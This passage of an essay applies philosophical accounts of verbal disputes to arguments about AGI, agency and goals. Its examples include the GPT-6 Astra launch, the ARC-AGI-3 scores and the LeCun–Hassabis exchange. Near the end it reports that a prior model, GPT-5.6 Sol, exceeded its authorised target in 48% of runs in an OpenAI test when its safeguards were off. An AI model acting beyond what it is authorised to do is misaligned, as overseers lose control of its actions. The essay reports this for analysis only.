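# Verbal disputes about AGI, agency and goals in arguments over AI risk

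## When is a disagreement only about words, and how can one tell?

A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about the world that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Philosophers study such disputes mostly to find out which of their own quarrels are worth continuing, but the same question comes up in arguments over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. People on both sides rely on a few words, chiefly "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "superintelligence", "agent" and "goal", and often use them in different senses, so some of their disagreements may be verbal.

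The standard example comes from William James's *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). On a camping trip, James returned from a walk to find everyone arguing about a squirrel clinging to a tree trunk, with a man on the far side. The man runs round the tree to see the squirrel, but it moves just as fast and keeps the trunk between them. He certainly goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split on whether he goes round the squirrel, and each side wanted James's vote. James replied that it depends on what they meant by "going round". If they meant being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does. If they meant being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, he doesn't, because its belly faces him the whole time. Most of the campers accepted this, but one or two of the more heated called it a "shuffling evasion" and insisted that they meant plain English "round".

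James drew the general rule from the episode that people should drop a dispute if they can find no practical difference it would make to anyone if one side were right. That rule is a good start, but it doesn't distinguish disputes about words from other disputes that make no practical difference. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives the fullest account of how to tell them apart.

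Chalmers starts from a definition that many people would give. Two people have a verbal dispute when they use one sentence to express two different propositions and agree about both propositions. One camper affirms that the man passes through the compass points, the other denies that he passes the squirrel's front and back, and each would accept the other's point. Chalmers calls this a narrowly verbal dispute and thinks the definition leaves out too many cases. People usually intend a word to mean whatever it means in their community, even when they are wrong about what that is. Suppose both campers defer to ordinary English in this way, and "go round" has a single meaning in ordinary English. Then one of them affirms what the other denies, and one of them is mistaken, even though their dispute is still only about words.

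Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, takes an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American remarks that more than seven billion people live on Earth. A German who speaks good English replies that this is absurd and that there are far fewer. In German, *Billion* means 10¹², and he assumes that the English word does too, but it means 10⁹. Because he is speaking English, what he has said is false, even though he and the American agree about how many people there are.

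Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence S "broadly verbal" when the parties disagree about the meaning of a word T in S, and their dispute over S arises "wholly in virtue of" that disagreement. The disagreement about T must explain the dispute, not just cause it. If two people come to dislike each other after arguing about a word, and then quarrel about everything else as a result, those later quarrels aren't verbal. A rougher test, which is easier to use, is whether reasonable parties would agree about S if they came to agree about what T means. In his lecture slides, *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, Chalmers gives the example that people who settle what "planet" means will agree about whether Pluto is a planet, but people who settle what "killed" means may still disagree about whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

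Cohnitz objects that the main definition assumes that speakers have beliefs about what their words mean, whereas young children seem to use words perfectly well before they can think about words at all. The rougher version avoids this problem because it depends only on what would happen if the parties agreed, and Cohnitz thinks it is nearer the truth. In a book chapter that revises the article, Chalmers offers to call disputes of the broad kind "schmerbal" if someone objects that they aren't really "verbal", since the label doesn't matter.

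Most real disputes are partly verbal, arising both from different meanings and from different beliefs about the facts. Two neighbours might argue about whether their town is safe when one means only that crime is low, the other is counting traffic as well as crime, and they also disagree about how many burglaries there were last year. Agreement can also be verbal, when people accept the same sentence only because they understand it differently. This is harder to notice than a verbal dispute because nobody is arguing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of AI, gave an example in 2008. If a group of futurists is asked whether we will have artificial intelligence in thirty years, perhaps half will say yes and congratulate one another. If they then have to describe what they expect to see without using the phrase "artificial intelligence", their expectations may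 turn out to clash.

For Chalmers, "verbal" describes a dispute between particular people, never a sentence on its own. The campers' argument was verbal because they agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at every moment. Two other people might agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, and their dispute over the same sentence would be factual. So we can't tell whether a dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" is verbal until we know who is arguing and what they already accept.

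A verbal dispute can still matter. Whether an act counts as "murder" or "torture" may in one sense be a question about a word, but criminal sentences and reputations depend on the answer. Chalmers reserves "merely verbal" for disputes in which nothing the parties care about depends on how they use the word. The squirrel dispute is merely verbal, but the astronomers' dispute over Pluto arguably isn't. In *Modeling Metadisputes*, Kocurek imagines two astronomers who know all the facts, including how each of them uses "planet", and still disagree because they are engaged in a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about how a word ought to be used. A dispute can also be pointless without being verbal, such as one over whether the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits.

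### The method of elimination

The obvious way to detect a verbal dispute is to ask both sides what they mean. Often this fails, because people can use a word competently for years without being able to define it. Chalmers proposes taking the word away instead, and calls this the method of elimination. Given a dispute over a sentence S that might be verbal with respect to a word T:

1. Ban T. To save time, ban its undisputed synonyms and close relatives as well.
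2. Using only the words that are left, look for a sentence S′ that the parties disagree about, where the disagreement over S′ is not itself verbal and is part of the dispute over S.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a substantive dispute close by. If there is none, the dispute was wholly verbal.

Step 2 needs some care because any two people disagree about something. Under Chalmers's working test, a disagreement over S′ is part of a disagreement over S if agreeing that S′ is true would lead the parties, being reasonable, to agree that S is true, and agreeing that S′ is false would lead them to agree that S is false. The link must also not depend on what the disputed word means. For example, two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should choose their terms for scientific usefulness.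 Settling that might settle the question about Pluto, but only by settling what "planet" should mean, so it doesn't count.

If the parties find a clear disagreement in the remaining vocabulary, they can argue about that, and will probably argue better. If they suspect that this disagreement is also verbal, they can ban the new word too and repeat the process. If they find no disagreement, they can drop the matter or discuss the word for its own sake. But if T expresses what Chalmers calls a bedrock concept, one so basic that no other words can state the issue (the moral "ought" is a candidate), they may still disagree about something real.

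Chalmers's main example is the old argument over whether free will is compatible with determinism, the thesis that earlier events fix everything that happens. He tests whether the dispute is verbal by barring the phrase "free will" and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Some pairs of philosophers will still disagree over whether people could be morally responsible in a deterministic world, so their dispute is substantive. Other pairs will agree that determinism leaves room for a modest degree of moral responsibility but rules out any higher degree, such as the kind that would justify punishing people simply because they deserve it. They differ only over how much responsibility the phrase "free will" implies, so their dispute is verbal. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson might be a pair of the substantive kind, and J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom a pair of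 the verbal kind, although all four are disputing the same sentence.

Chalmers proposes a shortcut for disputes of the form "What is X?", which he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one side says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Both sides stop using the word "freedom" and call the first ability freedom-1 and the second freedom-2. They then check whether they still disagree about anything involving either. If they disagree over whether moral responsibility requires freedom-2, they know what to argue about. If they agree that freedom-1 is worth something, that freedom-2 would be worth more, and on everything else involving the two abilities, their argument over what freedom "is" was verbal.

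People usually still ask which of the two is *really* freedom, much as James's heated campers wanted plain English "round" and no distinctions. Chalmers replies that this remaining question can only be about usage. Linguistics or a survey can establish which sense English speakers have in mind, and that matters if, say, somebody has offered a prize on condition that the man goes round the squirrel. But once the parties agree about everything freedom-1 and freedom-2 involve, including their value, they will learn nothing more about human action from the survey. This seems right for most words. It is least convincing for the words that people treat as basic, which Chalmers exempts.

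### Two other tests

Eli Hirsch, who wanted to show that philosophers' disputes about whether composite objects such as tables exist are verbal, offers a different test. On this test, a dispute is verbal when each side's claims come out true in the language of an imagined community that talks as that side does and is otherwise just like ours. Hirsch's *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense* (2005) begins with an acquaintance who maintained that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. By the principle of charity, an interpreter should, other things being equal, read people's words so that what they agree in saying comes out true or at least reasonable. If a whole community talked as she does, "cup" would therefore mean any vessel made for drinking, and "a glass is a cup" would be true in their language, while "a glass is not a cup" is true in ours. Notre Dame Philosophical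 Reviews' *Quantifier Variance and Realism*, a review of Hirsch's essays, quotes a shorter version of the test, in which each side ought to grant that the other "speaks the truth in its own language".

Such charity has limits, which allow the test to identify disputes that aren't verbal. A friend of Hirsch's claims that a ball thrown into the air comes down much faster than it went up. We can imagine a community of people who all say this, but we can't sensibly read their words as true, because they would take the claim back after a few experiments. Hirsch calls this consideration "charity to retraction", meaning that an interpreter has to respect what people would withdraw given new evidence as well as what they now say. Someone who looks at eighteen rows of seven coins and says there are 146 will retract that after counting them, so their dispute with anyone who says 126 is not verbal.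 Hirsch thinks most disputes outside philosophy are substantive in this way. If two people disagree about whether there is life on other planets, for example, he thinks nobody would know how to begin interpreting both as right.

Chalmers and Hirsch give different verdicts on some cases. Suppose everybody agrees that Sue said something false that she believed to be true. One person says she lied, because he thinks any false statement is a lie, though on reflection he would see that the word doesn't mean this. Chalmers would call the dispute over whether she lied merely verbal, like the squirrel dispute. Hirsch's test appears to make it substantive, since a community of people like this speaker would also take the claim back on reflection, and so would be wrong in their own language. Hirsch accepts this result in the similar case of a student who thinks that doing something by accident is the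 same as doing it by mistake. Chalmers's verdict is more useful for arguments about the world, because it depends on whether the parties disagree about anything besides language. But charity to retraction is also useful, because asking each side what evidence would make them withdraw the claim is quick and works even when nobody can find a replacement sentence.

Yudkowsky's advice to "taboo your words" is close to the method of elimination and predates Chalmers's article by three years. The name comes from a party game in which players have to get a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of a list of related words. Yudkowsky applies it to the old puzzle of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Albert says it does and Barry says it doesn't. If neither can use the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree sets off vibrations in the air, and Barry that it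 causes no one to hear anything. These claims don't contradict each other. If "vibrations" causes trouble, it can be banned too, and so on down to the equation for a wave if necessary.

Yudkowsky is stricter than Chalmers in one respect. He tells people to describe what they would observe and what mechanism produces it, without inventing a new word to replace the old one. Chalmers's subscript gambit does invent new words, although it ties each to a stated definition. Yudkowsky's rule makes it harder to carry the old confusion over to a new word. But it also assumes that anything worth disagreeing about can be described in terms of observations and mechanisms, which somebody who thinks that moral questions go beyond both will not accept. This is a small drawback in arguments about what AI systems will do, where most of the claims are about behaviour and its causes.

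### What the method cannot do

Chalmers presents the method of elimination as a heuristic, and says it is neither a definition nor a mechanical procedure. Its second step is to look for a disagreement that is not verbal, so anyone using it must already be able to recognise some disputes as verbal and others as substantive. They can then use the clear cases to sort out the unclear ones. A person who doubted the distinction would get nothing from the method. It can also give a false alarm when a wholly verbal dispute happens to be tied up with a separate factual disagreement. Chalmers isn't worried by this, because the two people will at least end up discussing something real.

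When people disagree about whether a dispute is verbal, Kocurek argues, the principle of charity may not settle the question. If two philosophers disagree about whether tables exist but say they mean the same thing by "exist", a charitable interpreter could believe them about the meaning, in which case at least one of them is wrong about tables. Or the interpreter could count them both right about tables, in which case they are wrong about meaning the same thing. Kocurek thinks there may be no fact about which reading is correct, but doesn't claim to have shown this. The difficulty is worst when the parties agree on every observation and no experiment could decide between them. It is less severe in most arguments over AI, because the parties expect different things to happen.

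A question can be a good one even if the people debating it talked past each other. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, separates the dispute from the question. "Is the pope a bachelor?" is a poor question because "bachelor" could equally well mean an unmarried man or an unmarried man who is free to marry, and the answer depends on which is meant. "Was Kant a bachelor?" is a better question because the answer is yes on either meaning. People could still get confused about the word when discussing Kant, but the question would remain a good one after they cleared up the confusion. Knoll adds that calling a careful debate merely verbal is a serious accusation, and that whoever makes it has the burden of proof. Similarly, if two people turn out to have meant different things by "AGI", that is no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

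### Does the program know French?

In an invented case, Nadia and Tom use a program that translates between French and English. They have read the same few thousand translations, marked the same mistakes, and agree about everything the program does, but Nadia says it knows French and Tom says it doesn't. People have similar arguments about real systems, usually over the word "understand". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that differing assumptions about what understanding requires often drive these arguments more than disagreement over evidence does. Whether that is true of Nadia and Tom depends on what else they agree about.

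Suppose first that Nadia and Tom agree about how the program works. It has learned the patterns of French from a huge number of example sentences, and it has no camera or microphone, so it can't check a sentence against the world. They also agree that it would translate a new rental agreement well and new texts in Marseille slang badly, and that it feels nothing when it translates Racine. Now suppose they can't use "knows French", "understands", "speaks" or "fluent". Nadia states her side by saying that the program turns French sentences into English ones that a bilingual reader would accept, about 98 times in 100. Tom agrees. He says that if you put the program in a room, it couldn't tell you in French whether the window was open, and Nadia agrees.

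So they use subscripts to separate two senses of "know." To know-1 French is to translate it reliably, and to know-2 French is to be able to use it to talk about one's surroundings. Both accept that the program knows-1 French and does not know-2 French. They also agree on what knowing-1 is good for, since both would trust the program with the rental agreement and neither would send it out to guide tourists. They have nothing left to disagree about, so the dispute was verbal. It is also verbal by Hirsch's test. Nadia's sentence is true in a community where everybody calls such programs French-speakers, and no discovery about the program would get her to take it back, but a dictionary definition might.

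Whether the dispute is *merely* verbal depends on the context. It is if Nadia and Tom are just chatting over lunch. But if their employer has signed a contract to pay for a system that "knows French", a lot of money depends on how a court interprets the phrase, so they should keep arguing.

In a second version of the case, Nadia and Tom have still read the same translations and agree about every one, but Nadia thinks the program has learned the grammar of French, and Tom thinks it combines phrases it has stored. Even with the same words banned as before, Nadia can now make a claim that Tom rejects. For example, a page could explain a made-up verb, *glaver*, in its first line and then use it in every tense. Nadia says the program will translate the whole page correctly, while Tom says it will go wrong as soon as the verb appears in a form it hasn't been shown.

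This sentence passes both of Chalmers's conditions. If the program handles *glaver*, Tom will admit that it knows French. If it fails, Nadia will withdraw her claim, as charity to retraction also requires in a substantive dispute. They can find out in an afternoon. If the program gets the meaning right throughout but slips on a few tenses, they may start arguing about whether it translated the page "correctly". They should then ban "correctly" and start again, perhaps by asking how many words a bilingual editor would change.

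### Three results, and the argument they bear on

Clarifying a word can do one of three things to a dispute. It can end the disagreement, as in Nadia and Tom's first argument. It can show that the disagreement is about another question, as when their second argument moved from "knows French" to an invented verb. Or it can leave the dispute standing, because both sides meant the same thing from the start. The people counting coins mean the same by "coin" and "row", so clarifying those words won't reconcile their counts of 126 and 146. The result depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on. Nadia and Tom's arguments over the same sentence had two different results, and an argument with a third person might have another.

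A dispute that survives clarification may be easy to settle, like the one about the coins. Or it may be a deep disagreement, which persists because the parties lack shared standards for settling it. They can agree on what their words mean and still differ over what counts as a good reason, perhaps because they start from different hinge commitments, which are convictions that a person's inquiry takes for granted and does not itself support with reasons.

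The usual argument that AI could end in catastrophe can be set out in four steps, and the disputed words appear at specific points in it.

1. People build very capable AI systems. This is where "AGI" and "superintelligence" come in.
2. These systems are agents with goals. Both "agent" and "goal" appear here.
3. Their goals differ from ours. "Goal" appears again.
4. Humans lose control of the systems, and the result is a catastrophe. No new disputed word appears, but the step draws on all the earlier ones: humans lose control because the systems are capable enough to get their way and act in pursuit of goals that we don't share.

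Each of these words has at least two senses. "AGI" has several incompatible definitions, and "intelligence", which is part of both terms in step 1, has many. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites a two-decade-old survey that collected more than seventy definitions of "intelligence". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, while others use the word more loosely. An "agent" may be anything that acts rather than merely responds, or only something that makes its own plans. A system may have a "goal" because somebody typed one in, because its behaviour consistently tends towards some outcome, or because something inside it represents that outcome and steers towards it.

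This causes two problems. First, an argument can look sound only because it uses the same word in different senses. Someone who accepts step 2 in a weak sense of "goal" hasn't yet accepted what step 4 requires if step 4 relies on a stronger sense. Second, someone who rejects a step may not be rejecting what its defenders believe. A critic who says that AI systems are not agents, meaning that they have no inner life, can agree with everything a defender of step 2 expects those systems to do.

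## Is the dispute over whether AGI has arrived about words?

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Other people looked at the same test results and said it hadn't. When people agree about what a system scored but disagree about what to call it, their dispute may well be verbal. A December 2025 exchange between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether general intelligence exists may also be verbal, and LeCun himself described it as largely a matter of vocabulary. The method of elimination suggests that both disputes are mostly verbal, although each is closely related to a substantive disagreement.

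### What people said about Astra

Brockman hedged on whether AGI had arrived. He personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived. He thought instead that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

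Huang was blunter, but his use of the word has varied. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier times that Huang announced AGI. On a podcast in March, Huang defined it as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, a test that his September post left out. TechSpot reports that he also told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, though AGI is supposed to be general.

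Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial motive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips.

The most informative reply came from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests, because it had measured Astra's most striking result. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, while earlier frontier models scored about 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, which differ because of the "harness", the software that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard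 harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that Astra writes for itself. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories. With the second harness, and at its highest setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize called this a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Yet OpenAI's launch post fairly quoted another member of the foundation, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra was the best model ARC Prize had ever tested. The two organisations agreed about the scores and how impressive they were.

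AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists other results that OpenAI reported, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests workflow automation. It adds that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold for AGI.

### Five senses of "AGI"

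When people don't say which sense of "AGI" they mean, Chalmers's subscript gambit can make it clear by giving each sense its own subscript. The subscripts here are words, because numbers would be easy to confuse with the numbered ARC-AGI tests.

*AGI-work* comes from OpenAI's founding charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, points out in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A system could therefore, in principle, start or stop qualifying as AGI-work because the labour market changed.

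The term *AGI-level* comes from Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which grades a system's performance separately from the range of tasks it can do. The grades are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman", and DeepMind ties them to percentiles of human performance. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the "competent" grade matches what most people had previously meant by AGI.

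*AGI-profile* is the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025, which Marcus helped to develop. To meet it, a system has to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability. These areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' best-tested model of human mental abilities. Excelling in some areas doesn't make up for a serious weakness in another.

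*AGI-learning* comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests. He thinks performance is the wrong thing to measure, because enough preparation can produce a high score at almost anything. He cares instead about how efficiently a system picks up skills it wasn't prepared for. ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

*AGI-breadth* is the least demanding sense of the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the two reasoned that generality and skill are independent. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could do an open-ended range of things that nobody had trained them to do.

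| Sense | What it measures | Does it apply to Astra? | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-work | How much economically valuable work systems do better than people | Unknown | Results across most occupations |
| AGI-level ("competent" or above) | Performance over a wide range of tasks, against human percentiles | Unknown; earlier models were only "emerging" | An agreed set of tests, and Astra's results on it |
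| AGI-profile | Match with a well-educated adult in ten areas of ability | Probably not; 2025 models failed on long-term memory | Astra's results in all ten areas |
| AGI-learning | Efficiency in learning unfamiliar skills | Within ARC-AGI-3's games, yes with OpenAI's harness; beyond them, unknown | Tests of open-ended skills outside games |
| AGI-breadth | Range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes, and to models from 2023 | None |

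Brockman, Huang, Marcus and ARC Prize could all accept every row of this table. A person's answer to whether Astra is AGI depends on which row they have in mind. The answer is yes for one row, probably no for another and unknown for several others.

Psychologists use "general" in a sense that differs from all five. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and "general intelligence" is the single factor that best summarises this correlation. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) ran the same analysis on 19 language models and five tests, and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. On a similar set of four tests, its share fell to 64% among models released after September 2024, when companies began to build models specialised for reasoning, though there were only four models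 in that group. In this sense, language models had plenty of general intelligence when they were much weaker than Astra, and may since have lost some of it. The correlation also describes a population of models, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular model is AGI.

### How one body of evidence gave several verdicts

In June 2026, a few months before Astra's release, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examined a similar case. It introduces DAF-AGI, a framework for deciding whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle public claims, and applies it to the argument, common between 2023 and 2025, that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

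If "AGI" means beating people at some chosen set of tasks, it can follow that AGI has arrived, provided everyone accepts the choice of tasks. Under the charter's definition, nobody had enough evidence about AI replacing workers to say whether it had arrived. DeepMind had rated the systems of the time as "emerging". Those systems fell short on Hendrycks and colleagues' profile because of poor long-term memory. They also fell short on Chollet's approach, since the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which people find easy. Other researchers think no single definition is possible or even desirable, so they refuse to give a verdict.

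The paper attributes much of the argument's appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". The psychological definition requires a system to match the adult in every area, while the argument only requires it to beat the adult at many individual tasks. A runner would make the same mistake if he called himself a better triathlete than most because he could beat them at running and swimming, though he had never learned to ride a bicycle.

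One person chose, grouped and scored the definitions, and the paper acknowledges that nobody else has yet tested the framework. The main finding depends little on the scoring, though, because it requires only that the definitions measure different things. The paper also concludes that further evidence about what AI can do won't settle the dispute by itself. This holds as long as the definitions give different answers, but those answers can change quickly. By November 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The testing conditions differ from those of the 2025 competition, but the low score that counted against AGI in the paper no longer describes the best models.

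### Who disagrees with whom about Astra

Apart from claims that use the words "AGI" or "general intelligence", it is hard to find anything that Brockman or ARC Prize has asserted about Astra and the other has denied. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and so don't represent the complexity of the real world, but Brockman hasn't said that they do. He gave particular weight to Astra's skill at operating a computer, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. Judging by what they have said so far, clarifying those terms would settle the dispute. They might still disagree about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar job as readily as an unfamiliar game, since Brockman might say yes and ARC Prize would want to see the evidence.

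The argument over which of the two scores is really Astra's is the same kind of dispute. If "Astra" means the model with the minimal equipment that every competitor gets, it scored 62.7%. If it means the model with the memory features that OpenAI built for it, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels, which is an example of the subscript gambit.

"Efficiently", the key word in Chollet's definition, may need the same treatment. Astra is efficient in the sense that it needs few actions to master a new game. Joscha Bach, who promoted the idea of AGI when it was unfashionable, objects that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first. Both sides are right about what they count, but Bach is counting all the experience that goes into a system, while ARC Prize is counting only what happens inside the game.

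Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and was confident it would fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. His dispute with Brockman is also about words, because Brockman could agree with both statements. Someone can think AGI has arrived without thinking it has every human ability.

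The dispute between Marcus and the consultancy Forrester also seems to be about words, at least for now. In 2025 Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools, and it judges that Astra just about reaches the lowest of four stages. Marcus prefers a list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. One is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adult could do. Forrester complains that such a standard is closer to superintelligence. But Forrester also calls Astra "barely competent", says that it loses what it has learned when a run ends, and finds it weak at working with people. A sceptic could accept all of that description and object only to calling Astra AGI.

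Marcus's dispute with Huang is different because Huang's post did not define AGI, which left Marcus little to deny. If Huang still meant the ability to create a billion-dollar company, the two could look for a company created that way. Gil Luria, an analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, says that until somebody builds one with an AI model the idea is "a hypothetical". But Marcus's main objection was that Huang was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Even if the two clarified their terms and agreed about Astra's abilities, they could still disagree about who should decide what counts as AGI and on what evidence.

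People had similar arguments before Astra. In a comment in *Nature* earlier in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that human-level intelligence is already here. "Human-level" can mean being about as good as a typical person at most things, or having all of a typical person's important abilities. Suppose a critic replies that current models can't remember last week's work. If the four accept this and say they meant "human-level" in the first sense, the two sides don't disagree about the models. If they say instead that the weakness makes little difference to what a model can accomplish, the dispute is substantive and is now about how much memory matters.

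Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the edge of the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving there from New York can estimate how many days the trip will take without knowing exactly where the region begins. Once she is thirty miles from Berkeley, whether she has arrived depends on which map she uses. This comparison explains why such arguments have multiplied. Nobody needed to choose between AGI-work and AGI-profile when no system was close to either, but Astra falls inside some of the boundaries and perhaps outside others. If the comparison is right, the arguments should fade again, because a driver in the middle of San Francisco is in the Bay Area on every map. A system that could do any job as well as a person, and learn new ones as quickly, would satisfy all five definitions.

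### LeCun and Hassabis on "general"

In December 2025 LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. For example, he said, people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange.

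Hassabis thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But in his view, a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and human brains and current AI models both come close to this.

We can replace the word "general" with what each man means by it. A system is general-L if it is good at every kind of problem within the time and memory it actually has, which seems to be the standard that LeCun says people fail. It is general-H if it could learn anything computable given as much time, memory and data as it needed. Hassabis agrees that people aren't general-L, since he says that even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his generation, doesn't play perfectly. LeCun's argument, in turn, gives no reason to deny that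 people are general-H. He says that we play chess badly because we lack memory, but Hassabis's definition allows as much memory as the learner needs. Hassabis also finds it amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather invented chess, but LeCun can grant this and still say that they play it badly. LeCun was therefore right that their disagreement over whether general intelligence exists is about vocabulary, and clarifying the terms dissolves it.

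On the same podcast, however, LeCun made a claim about what a method can achieve, which doesn't depend on the word "general". He said that "tokenizing the world", or turning everything into the units that language models predict, will never produce the kind of intelligence the industry is promising. He called people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", and observed that robots still can't do what any cat can. His claim about the method could be put as a prediction that no system trained mainly by predicting tokens will learn to clear a stranger's kitchen with as little practice as a teenager needs.

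By Chalmers's working test, LeCun's claim about what token prediction can achieve isn't part of his dispute with Hassabis, because the two could settle that question and still disagree about whether to call human intelligence general. Hassabis's reply doesn't contradict the claim either. Even if today's models could in theory learn anything, given unlimited time and data, they might still be hopeless at learning to clear a kitchen this decade. So the exchange itself doesn't show what Hassabis thinks current methods will achieve in practice.

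Adam Brown, a DeepMind researcher, argued in an earlier debate with LeCun that simple next-token prediction, at large enough scale, produces the complexity that people recognise as understanding. LeCun expects progress from this approach to stall. They still disagree when their dispute is stated without "AGI" or "general", so clarifying those words doesn't resolve it, although "understanding" would probably have to be removed too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that a "minimal AGI" able to handle many human cognitive tasks could arrive as early as 2028. His dispute with LeCun is partly verbal, because both predictions could come true if those tasks don't include anything a cat does.

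### What they can still disagree about

The first step in the argument for catastrophe is that people build very capable systems. Whether Astra should be called "AGI" doesn't settle how capable it is, but three recurring questions in the debate are relevant to its capability.

The first is whether models can learn on the job. Forrester says that they don't adapt to a colleague's preferences over months, as a person would. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores memories in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in a scratchpad of notes, and that notes have worked far better than anyone had reason to expect. ARC Prize's results suggest that the detail sometimes matters a good deal. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with only its notes and 98.6% when the harness also preserved its reasoning. People could end up disputing the word "learn" too, but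 they can avoid it by asking whether a model improves as much over six months in a job as a person who started on the same day. Brockman and Forrester could answer this differently while agreeing about every definition in the table.

Reliability is another such question. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked GPT-5.6, which came before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Astra may need less supervision. In an OpenAI test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, so somebody would still have to check much of its work. The published figures need checking too, because The Next Web reports that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's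 launch post, which measures how often Astra makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and back again.

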